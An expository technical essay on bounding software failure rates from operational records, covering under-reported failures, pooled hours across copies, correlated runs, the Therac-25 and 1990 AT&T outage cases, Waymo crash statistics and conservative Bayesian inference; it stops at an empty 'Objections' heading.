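Suppose that users record each failure with probability d, independently of the others. If failures occur at a rate λ, recorded failures occur at a rate dλ, so the chance of an empty record after T hours is e<sup>−dλT</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

λ = 3.0 / (dT)

Missing half the failures therefore weakens a clean record as much as losing half the hours. For a function that acts on demand, the bound on the pfd is 3.0/(dn) after n demands. The 2,000 controllers, with 3.5 × 10⁷ hours and no recorded dangerous failures, have these bounds:

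| Share of failures recorded | 95% bound per hour |
|---|---|
| All | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

If users miss more than about one failure in seven, the bound is no longer in the SIL 3 band.

If nobody knows d, the fraction of dangerous failures that users record, the record puts no upper bound on the failure rate λ. Suppose the controllers fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 350 times in two years. If users record only one failure in 1,000, there is a 70% chance that the record is empty. The chance is also 70% if the controllers fail once in 100 million hours and users record every failure. The record limits only the product dλ, so to bound λ the manufacturer needs separate evidence that d is above some minimum.

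An average value of d can also mislead. Suppose the controller can fail by freezing, which sets off an alarm, or by acting on an old pressure reading, which does not. If users report every freeze but never notice an old reading, the clean record limits the rate of freezes to 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ but doesn't limit the rate of the other failure. Ferrell and Ferrell ask in their worksheets whether the software displays a message when it makes an error, since some products continue with wrong results.

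### How failures go missing

Users often tolerate faults, and Ferrell and Ferrell note that those who find a workaround may stop reporting the problem. They add that suppliers may not ask for reports of a problem they already know about. If one firmware fault causes dangerous failures in five controllers and the supplier logs only the first, the calculated 95% bound is 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

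Restarting a unit can remove both the symptom and the evidence. A technician who finds a frozen controller will probably switch it off and on again, and may not mention the freeze if the controller then works. Restarts can also keep a fault from showing, as with the overflowing millisecond counter. Ferrell and Ferrell discuss the Patriot air-defence system, which was crippled by an uncorrected clock error after it had been on for days instead of the hours its designers expected.

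Warranty data can miss later failures because a customer may replace a broken unit without telling the manufacturer once the warranty has expired. If the controllers' warranty lasts one year and no reports arrive after that, the manufacturer should count only the first year's hours, which doubles the bound.

The operating time can be wrong too. If 500 of the 2,000 controllers were spares on a shelf, the fleet ran for only 2.6 × 10⁷ hours and the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, even if users reported every failure.

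Finally, another safeguard can mask a failure. A relief valve might release the pressure after the controller fails to act, or a second controller might act instead. The plant then has no accident to report, so the first controller's failure may go unrecorded.

### How hardware interlocks hid a software fault

The Therac-20, a predecessor of the Therac-25, had a masked fault of this kind. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to two fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. But the Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on, so the error only tripped fuses and breakers.

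At the University of Chicago, this happened up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger heard about the Therac-25's software problem and began to experiment. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same error.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25 but did not keep all of the older machine's hardware protection. The Therac-20's lack of injuries was evidence only about its software and interlocks working together. To assess the software, someone would have had to investigate every blown fuse as a possible software failure.

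Manufacturers can recover some masked failures by recording each time a safeguard acts and finding out why. This works best if the safeguard is independent. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A software fault might then disable both the safety function and the backup that would have revealed its failure.

### Overdoses that looked like minor faults

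Hospitals and AECL also failed to recognise some of the Therac-25's own overdoses. In the first Tyler accident, a patient who should have received 180 rads received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. According to Leveson and Turner, the display showed a large underdose and a low-priority pause. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue. An automatic log of the display would have recorded a minor interruption and an underdose.

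AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and it gave another patient a fatal overdose four days later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the malfunction by editing the settings quickly. Being unable to reproduce a failure is therefore a poor reason to remove it from the record.

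Three overdoses had occurred at other hospitals before the first Tyler accident. The Tyler physicist said AECL told him it knew of none, although it knew of at least one, in Hamilton, Ontario. In Yakima, Washington, hospital staff investigated a patient's burns and X-rayed her heating pad, but recorded the injury as "cause unknown". They ruled out an overdose because AECL had added safety devices and claimed that its changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. They suspected the machine only about a year later, after a second overdose there. Claims that a machine is safe can therefore make its failure record less complete, because users look for other explanations when it fails.

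### When the record omits the type of failure

A record can contain every failure and still lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing an unsafe movement (a false negative). In the paper's low-detail record, the assessor knows the number of failures but not the type of each.

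Deciding whether an intervention was a failure can be difficult. Braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, and analysts may have to simulate what would have happened without it. The study assumes that analysts judge every case correctly. It also assumes that the monitor's decisions are independent and that the probabilities of both types of failure stay constant, which requires a fixed software version and stable driving conditions.

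Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that uses only the prior beliefs an assessor can justify and draws the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Before operation, their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and then wants 95% confidence in a slightly looser bound.

If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. For a bound of 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 8.4 × 10⁸ correct decisions in every case.

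The results change after one failure. Suppose the monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a particular bound, and then fails once. To regain that confidence, it needs this many further decisions without a failure:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, but not its type | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
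| The type, but only a lower limit on the total failure probability | No number is enough |

In the last case, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of error. Under the least favourable belief, a single error of that type proves the monitor is not good. If each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, such an error is strong evidence against the monitor but not proof. An assessor who does not know the type misses this evidence and regains confidence about 1,000 times too soon.

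A conservative method can therefore overstate confidence, because its conservatism applies only to the evidence it includes. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, the assessor would consider two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

The last row of the table depends on an extreme belief, which an assessor could reject with evidence that even good monitors sometimes make both types of error. The 10¹³ figure is more robust, because the same formulas would still require about 6 × 10¹² further decisions if the minimum probability of each type of error were 1,000 times higher, at 10⁻¹².

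In the same study, if the assessor doubts that decisions are independent, more correct decisions at first increase the assessor's worst-case confidence but eventually reduce it towards zero, because steady driving conditions can produce long runs without a failure even in a poor monitor.

The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into accident rates. They also leave out wrong labels and uncertain failure counts, so their study does not replace the correction for missed failures. Missing labels matter only once a failure has occurred, but missed failures can invalidate a record that shows none.

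The valve controller's manufacturer can deal with missing labels more simply, by counting a replacement as a dangerous failure if the only entry in the service report is "controller replaced".

### Estimating how many failures are missing

A record with no dangerous failures cannot show how often users report them. The manufacturer has to estimate the reporting rate, d, from minor faults, then argue that users would report dangerous failures at least as often. This is not always true, because in ordinary process control a valve that closes late may attract less attention than a blank screen.

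Engineers can check how complete the failure records are by examining units that customers have returned or retired. They read the error codes in each unit's memory and check whether the service records mention the same faults. Units retired because of age are a better sample than units returned because of a fault, since customers are more likely to have reported the faults in returned units.

Suppose the engineers find 12 faults and the service records contain six of them. The best estimate of d is 0.5, but such a small sample shows with 97.5% confidence only that d is at least 0.21. The manufacturer can combine this limit with a 97.5% bound on the rate of recorded failures. Each statement has at most a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the result has at least 95% confidence:

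3.69 / (0.21 × 3.5 × 10⁷) = 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is almost three times the bound if d were known to be exactly 0.5. Error codes also show only faults that the controller detected, so this method would miss the controller that used an old pressure reading without reporting an error.

Another method, capture-recapture, compares two independent reporting channels. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second sample. Suppose the plants' service reports contain 40 minor controller faults, a repair workshop's records contain 30, and 20 faults appear in both. The service reports caught 20 of the workshop's 30 faults, or two thirds. If they caught the same share of all faults, the total is

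40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the two channels recorded 50 different faults, so their combined d is 50/60, or 0.83. With no dangerous failures in either channel, the 95% bound is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just outside the SIL 3 band. This bound treats the estimate of 0.83 as exact, so the manufacturer should again use a lower limit for d.

The channels are rarely fully independent. An obvious fault is likely to appear in both, which makes the records look more complete than they are. If there were another 40 faults that neither channel could detect, the three counts would be the same, but the true total would be 100 and the true d would be 0.5. The method can also overestimate the number of missing faults if plants send a unit to the workshop instead of writing a service report, because the overlap is then too small. Engineers also need serial numbers and dates to tell whether two entries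 describe the same fault.

Channels that detect faults in different ways are less likely to miss the same faults. For example, a plant could compare operators' reports with proof test results.

The manufacturer should also audit the operating time. It can choose serial numbers at random, find out where each unit is, and compare the claimed hours with the unit's hour counter or the plant's power records. If the audit finds that a quarter of the controllers were in storage, and the two reporting channels together caught 83% of failures, the bound becomes

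3.0 / (0.83 × 0.75 × 3.5 × 10⁷) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

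## Can the hours of many copies be added together?

The valve controllers' total of 3.5 × 10⁷ hours comes from pooling, or adding up the operating time of many copies. The fleet ran for only two years, but the formulas treat its record as if one controller had run for 4,000 years.

Suppose 1,000 units each run for 1,000 hours and fail at a rate of λ per hour. Each unit has a probability of e<sup>−1,000λ</sup> of getting through without a failure. If the units fail independently, the probability that all of them do so is

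(e<sup>−1,000λ</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = e<sup>−1,000,000λ</sup>

One unit running for a million hours has the same probability of a clean record. The two records are equivalent under four conditions:

- The failure rate is constant, so an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.
- All the units are the same version.
- Their use is comparable, by the standard of closeness that the claim requires.
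- Their exposure is independent. One unit's failure does not cause another's, and the units do not all meet the same conditions at the same moment.

### Hardware and software

Pooling the hours of new hardware can hide wear-out. Suppose each controller has a capacitor that dries out, with a failure rate that rises with the square of its age and an average life of about five years. If 1,000 new controllers run for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, there is a 99% chance that no capacitor fails. With no failures, the million pooled hours give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which corresponds to a mean of 38 years between failures. A single controller running for a million hours would need about 22 new capacitors. Pooled hours are therefore evidence only about the ages the units have reached.

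Copies of a program share every fault. If 1,000 copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they all produce the same output, so 999 of the runs add no evidence. More copies add evidence only because they receive different inputs.

Suppose the 2,000 controllers are in 50 plants, 40 to a plant, and all the controllers in a plant sometimes read the same pressure from a shared pipe. During that time, the 40 controllers provide only as much evidence as one. If they have the same inputs for a share s of the time, and failures are equally likely at other times, each hour of operation at a plant provides s + 40(1 − s) hours of distinct evidence:

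| Share of time with identical inputs | Distinct hours in the record | 95% bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All | 8.8 × 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Copies that share inputs half the time lose only about half the evidence, but sharing them all the time moves the bound from the SIL 3 band to SIL 1.

### When an assessor doubts independence

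Assessors rarely know how much the inputs overlap. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculate the effect of merely suspecting that runs are correlated, using conservative Bayesian inference as Salako and Muhammad do. Their model adds one number to the usual formula, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, the runs are positively correlated, and failures and successes tend to come in streaks.

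In one example, a program completes 10⁵ runs without a failure, and the assessor rules out the possibility that the program is fault-free. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per run. If they initially assign a 0.35% probability to the runs being positively correlated, that bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

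This happens because of an extreme possibility. A program with a failure probability of 0.1 and perfectly correlated runs either always fails or never does, so it has a 90% chance of a clean record of any length. More testing cannot rule it out. But a program that fails independently once in 100,000 runs becomes less and less likely to have a clean record as testing continues. The assessor's worst-case confidence therefore rises at first and then falls, as it did in Salako and Muhammad's study. For an assessor who starts out 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, the formula that Salako and Zhao derive gives these levels of confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴:

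| Runs without a failure | Independence assumed | 0.35% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 88% |
| 65,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The last figure comes from the least favourable prior, in which even a good program fails once in 100,000 runs, so it doesn't mean that a million clean runs count against a program. If the assessor can justify a 70% belief that the program has no faults at all, confidence levels off at about 99.5% instead of falling. A few failures can also help, because a program whose runs were perfectly correlated could not produce both failures and successes.

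The model links each run only to the one before it, so it does not directly describe copies running at the same time. But the same problem arises when hours from many sites are pooled. Evidence that the sites receive different inputs may then be more useful than another million hours of operation.

### Faults that only a large fleet reveals

If the inputs do vary, pooling can reveal faults that no single user would find. The once-in-5,000-years faults that Littlewood and Strigini mention come from Adams's study of IBM software. One copy has a 0.2% chance of encountering a particular such fault in ten years. Together, the 2,000 controllers would have a 55% chance of encountering it in two years. If all 40 controllers in each plant always received the same inputs, the chance would be only 2%.

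Each such fault rarely causes a failure, but the failure rates of many faults can add up. A program with 100 of them would fail about once in 50 years at any one installation, and its user would probably consider it excellent. A manufacturer with 2,000 copies in service would see about 40 failures a year. If only five of the faults were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, too high for SIL 3.

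### The telephone outage of 15 January 1990

Even a large fleet with an excellent record can fail all at once. Littlewood and Strigini report that American telephone switches had reputedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. On 15 January 1990, a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance network. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reports that many of the 114 switching stations froze, and about half of all long-distance calls failed for much of the afternoon and night.

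*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's technical explanation of the crash. A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and, as was normal, stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. When it began sending calls again, the switches connected to it updated their records to show that it was back. A software flaw left the processor doing this update vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they corrupted some of the processor's data, and it had to restart. Each switch had a duplicate processor to take over, but another closely spaced pair of calls could disable the duplicate in the same way. The effect spread from switch to switch, and engineers needed nine hours to clear it.

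If the average switch was down for half of those nine hours, it used up 90 years of its allowance of three minutes a year.

The earlier record was a poor guide to this outage for two reasons. First, most of it came from different software. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, relays a trade magazine's report that AT&T had loaded the faulty program into all 114 switches in mid-December. By the outage, that version had run for about a month on each switch, or less than ten years across all the switches. Second, the switches did not fail independently, because they had the same flaw and trouble in one switch produced the messages that triggered it in others.

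Pooling still gives the right average number of failures when copies fail together, but it does not show whether 114 failures will happen on separate days or all at once. For a failure that disables every copy at once, the relevant exposure is calendar time. Suppose 114 switches run for ten years without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate of one switch is 3.0/1,140 per year, or about one failure in 380 years. The bound on the rate of events that disable the whole network is 3.0/10 per year, or about one every three years, and adding more switches would not lower it.

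*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a case study of the outage, notes that few other problems had affected the network so severely, and credits AT&T's careful hardware design and extensive testing. That is fair, but a record of few such severe problems is still a small sample.

### How far must driverless cars drive?

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of pooling. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculate how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is a separate trial and nobody dies, the formula for a clean record gives

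n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that the cars cause no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to 435 million miles. If the cars' fatality rate equaled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. Injuries are much easier to study, since human drivers are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About four million injury-free miles would show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release through test driving alone.

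The calculation relies on the usual pooling conditions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers update the cars during testing, so the failure rate may change. A fatal crash might also lead to a redesign that makes the old data obsolete. The paper suggests that a constant rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if a simpler safety system, which the updates do not affect, prevents most accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats a major software update or a move to another country as a change in the failure rate that requires a separate analysis.

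### Waymo's mileage and crash record

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its total through March was more than 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace it would cover the 275 million miles in about 16 months instead of 12.5 years.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that the US road safety regulator requires, which include even minor collisions. It compares them with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

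| Outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's crashes that treats the human rate as known, so they include only the uncertainty due to chance.

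For all three outcomes, the mileage is easily large enough to show a difference from the human rate. Results for individual cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would still have about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's record is not yet enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it includes deaths in the serious-injury category instead of reporting them separately. Its total is close to the 275-million-mile benchmark, but that benchmark assumes no deaths. The benchmark is also based on a national fatality rate that includes freeways and rural roads, and the rate may be different on the city streets where Waymo's cars operate.

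There are several possible objections to the comparison. The company publishes the results itself, although it also provides the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, and many of them drive older cars. Waymo answers part of this objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference. (Waymo describes this study as still under peer review.)

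Other differences are harder to assess. The human mileage data do not show the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities have little snow. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot obtain the report. Because there are so few serious crashes, a handful of missing ones would change the estimate, but even doubling the count would still leave a reduction of about 90%. Some human crashes also go unreported, and Waymo does not correct for these in the serious-injury category, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to its cars.

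The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, so a service with a different mix of roads and traffic could have a different overall reduction.

For certification, the main weakness is that the record combines every software release. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and says it assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect so far, but it provides much less evidence about the current version.

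Suppose a release stays in use for eight weeks. At the four million miles a week Waymo reported in an earlier update, it would cover 32 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, that distance would average about 21 injury crashes and 0.35 serious ones. If the release were twice as dangerous as average, the increase to about 43 injury crashes would be easy to notice, but there would still be a 50% chance of no serious crashes.

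A faulty update could also affect every car at once, as one did with the telephone switches. For that risk, the number of earlier updates matters more than the number of miles. If a fleet had received 30 comparable updates without a fleet-wide failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next update would cause one would still be about 10%.

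## Can other evidence reduce the hours required?

A software release that stays in use for eight weeks accumulates too few miles to show much about serious crashes. But an assessor usually has other evidence, such as how engineers designed and tested the product and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the operating record. The assessor uses the evidence to set a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the record.

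### How a prior changes the calculation

Suppose again that a controller is either good, with 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or bad, with 10⁻⁷. A good controller is e<sup>0.00000009 × T</sup> times more likely than a bad one to run for T hours without a dangerous failure, so such a record multiplies the odds that the controller is good by this factor. To be 95% sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1.

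| Prior belief that the controller is good | Prior odds | Factor needed | Clean hours | Time for 2,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 1.9 years |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 8.3 × 10⁶ | 6 months |

The classical formula requires 3.0 × 10⁷ hours, or 1.7 years, to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence. An assessor who has good reason to be 90% confident in that bound before counting any operating hours can save more than a year.

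The prior can also account for almost all of the final figure. In Littlewood and Strigini's million-hour example, 46 of the final 50 percentage points came from the prior, but someone who saw only the 50% might attribute it to the test.

### The trouble with convenient priors

A controller could have any failure rate, so a full prior needs a probability for every range of rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply such a prior. People tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees few products and rarely learns their true failure probabilities.

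Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, and some regulatory documents suggest doing so. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much confidence such a curve can add. In its example, the prior is uniform, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed.

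They then keep only the uniform prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the least favourable prior with these three probabilities, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 demands. The uniform prior required more than 40,000 fewer because it also specified the exact shape of the curve within each range, for which the assessor may have had no evidence.

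A pessimistic prior can still lead to an optimistic conclusion. Strigini and Povyakalo consider the belief that any fault would make a program fail on nearly every demand. This belief is pessimistic before testing, but it makes a single success almost prove that the program has no faults.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for a full prior. It has three steps:

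1. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support.
2. The method considers every prior that fits those beliefs.
3. The assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after the record.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to the road testing of driverless cars. If X is the unknown probability of a fatality per mile, the assessor's beliefs are

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p<sub>l</sub>) = 1

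The engineering goal, ε, is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better than human drivers. θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. That confidence might come from simulation or from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The lower limit, p<sub>l</sub>, is 10⁻¹⁵, because even perfect software could not prevent every fatal tyre or engine failure.

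Suppose the car has driven n miles without a fatality, and the claim is that X is at most p. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at ε, where a car that meets the goal is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a car that fails the claim is most likely to have one. The confidence is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach confidence C, the car therefore needs about

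n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a fatality. This is the same calculation as in the controller example, so the hours in that table also hold for an assessor who believes only that the rate is probably at most 10⁻⁸ and wants to claim at most 10⁻⁷.

The next table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The first row contains Zhao and colleagues' results and the RAND report's figure of 275 million miles. The conservative figures in the second row come from applying Zhao and colleagues' theorem to a record with one death.

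| Deaths in the record | Classical | Conservative, θ = 90% | Conservative, θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |

Without a death, the conservative method needs fewer miles than the classical one if θ is above about 49%. After one death, it needs several times more, even if the assessor began with 90% confidence. The least favourable prior then gives the good cars a fatality rate of 10⁻¹⁵. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not one of the good ones. If the assessor could justify a lower limit of 10⁻¹², the requirement would fall from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million.

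The method also needs more miles when the claim is close to the engineering goal. With θ at 90%, a claim 10% looser than the goal takes 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion for the classical formula. No mileage can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how likely such low rates are.

### The probability that software has no faults

For simple software, an assessor may be able to argue that it probably has no dangerous faults. The software's chance of never failing dangerously is at least as high as the probability that it has no such faults. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, an assessor could show either that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ or that it has a 90% chance of being fault-free.

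A belief that a system has no faults also carries over to a new use more easily than a failure rate does. If the new plant has the same range of demands and needs the same responses, the frequency of each kind of demand does not matter.

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to support a value for P, using either the developer's history of similar products that turned out to be fault-free or how many faults the developer's checks usually catch. As an example of the second, suppose programs of this kind average 0.5 dangerous faults before a formal proof, and the proof finds 90% of them. An average of 0.05 faults then remains, and if faults occur independently, about 95% of programs have none.

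Both arguments depend on past products, and nobody can be certain that those products were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore outline a weaker claim of "quasi-fault-freeness", which treats a product with a long clean history as having a very small pfd instead of zero.

Even a high P would probably not satisfy a regulator by itself. A 90% chance that an airliner's software has no catastrophic faults still leaves a 10% chance that it has some, and those faults might cause an accident on one flight in 100. Failure-free operation helps to rule this out. If faulty software has a pfd of q, then after a demands without a failure the chance of surviving b more is

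[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>a+b</sup>] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>a</sup>]

The assessor doesn't need to know q, because the calculation uses its least favourable value. That value is neither very large nor very small, since a large q would probably have caused a failure already and a very small one is unlikely to cause a failure soon. If the future period has as many demands as the past one, the chance of surviving it is at least 83% for a P of 0.5, and 97% for a P of 0.9. It was only 50% with the prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely.

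### Confidence for the next six months

A new airliner type might complete 1,000 test flights before certification, but its fleet could eventually make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights. No realistic test programme could cover that many. In their paper on software fault-freeness, Rushby and colleagues argue that a regulator initially needs confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the fleet's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

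Suppose the assessor can justify a P of 0.99, and the fleet grows from about four aircraft to about 40 over two years:

| Six-month period | Clean flights so far | Flights in this period | Worst-case chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.47% |
| Second | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.39% |
| Third | 12,000 | 18,000 | 0.33% |
| Fourth | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.25% |

Each row uses the value of q that is worst for that period, so the percentages should not be added. Before the first period, the chance of any failure in the type's whole life is at most 1%. If the airline started with 30,000 flights in the first six months, the worst-case chance of a failure in that period would be 0.86% instead of 0.47%.

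These are much weaker claims than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A 0.47% chance over 3,000 flights averages about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. Rushby and colleagues believe their theory explains how aviation certification works in practice, but they presented it as a hypothesis and proposed ways to test whether it works numerically and whether certifiers find it plausible.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) reverse the calculation for fleets of driverless vehicles. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable risk and calculates how much more the fleet can operate before exceeding it, a limit the paper calls the "confidence horizon". With a P of 0.99 and an acceptable risk of 0.25%, a fleet can operate as much again as it already has. After one clean year, a fleet of constant size can run for another year, but one that doubles in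 size reaches its horizon in six months. The decision-maker can therefore control the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

A dangerous failure proves that the software has a fault, so an assessor whose only belief was a 90% chance of fault-freeness would have no guaranteed confidence left. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows that more detailed beliefs can preserve some confidence. For example, the assessor might also have put 9% on a pfd above zero but no higher than 10⁻⁶, and 0.9% on a pfd between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The second belief is essential because the least favourable prior puts the whole 9% next to zero, where a failure is almost impossible. Even then, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands could not rise above 90.5%, however long the software ran without another failure.

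### Evidence from an earlier version or another place

Renewing confidence in this way assumes that the product and its use stay the same. After a software update or a move to a new city, the assessor may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the failure rate is no worse than before. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the old record still helps. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just enough for the 95% claim when θ is 90%. Version B then needs the following:

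| Belief that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that version A needed with no earlier record. The assessor began with 90% confidence that version A met the engineering goal, but has no such belief about version B itself, only that it is probably no worse than A. A very long record for version A can increase the miles that B needs, because the small chance that B is worse matters more as the assessor becomes more certain that A is excellent.

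*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets the assessor hold a direct belief about the new conditions as well. In its example, a car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer, when 9% of situations are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000.

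They find that 1,000 clean winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer situations, the winter record raises the guaranteed confidence from 84% to 90%. These percentages seem too high, because a prior can fit all the stated beliefs and still give only 83% and 85%. The exchange rate changes less, from about 120 summer situations to roughly 160. In either case, the old winter situations reduce the number of new summer ones needed, but each counts for much less than a new one.

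### Objections

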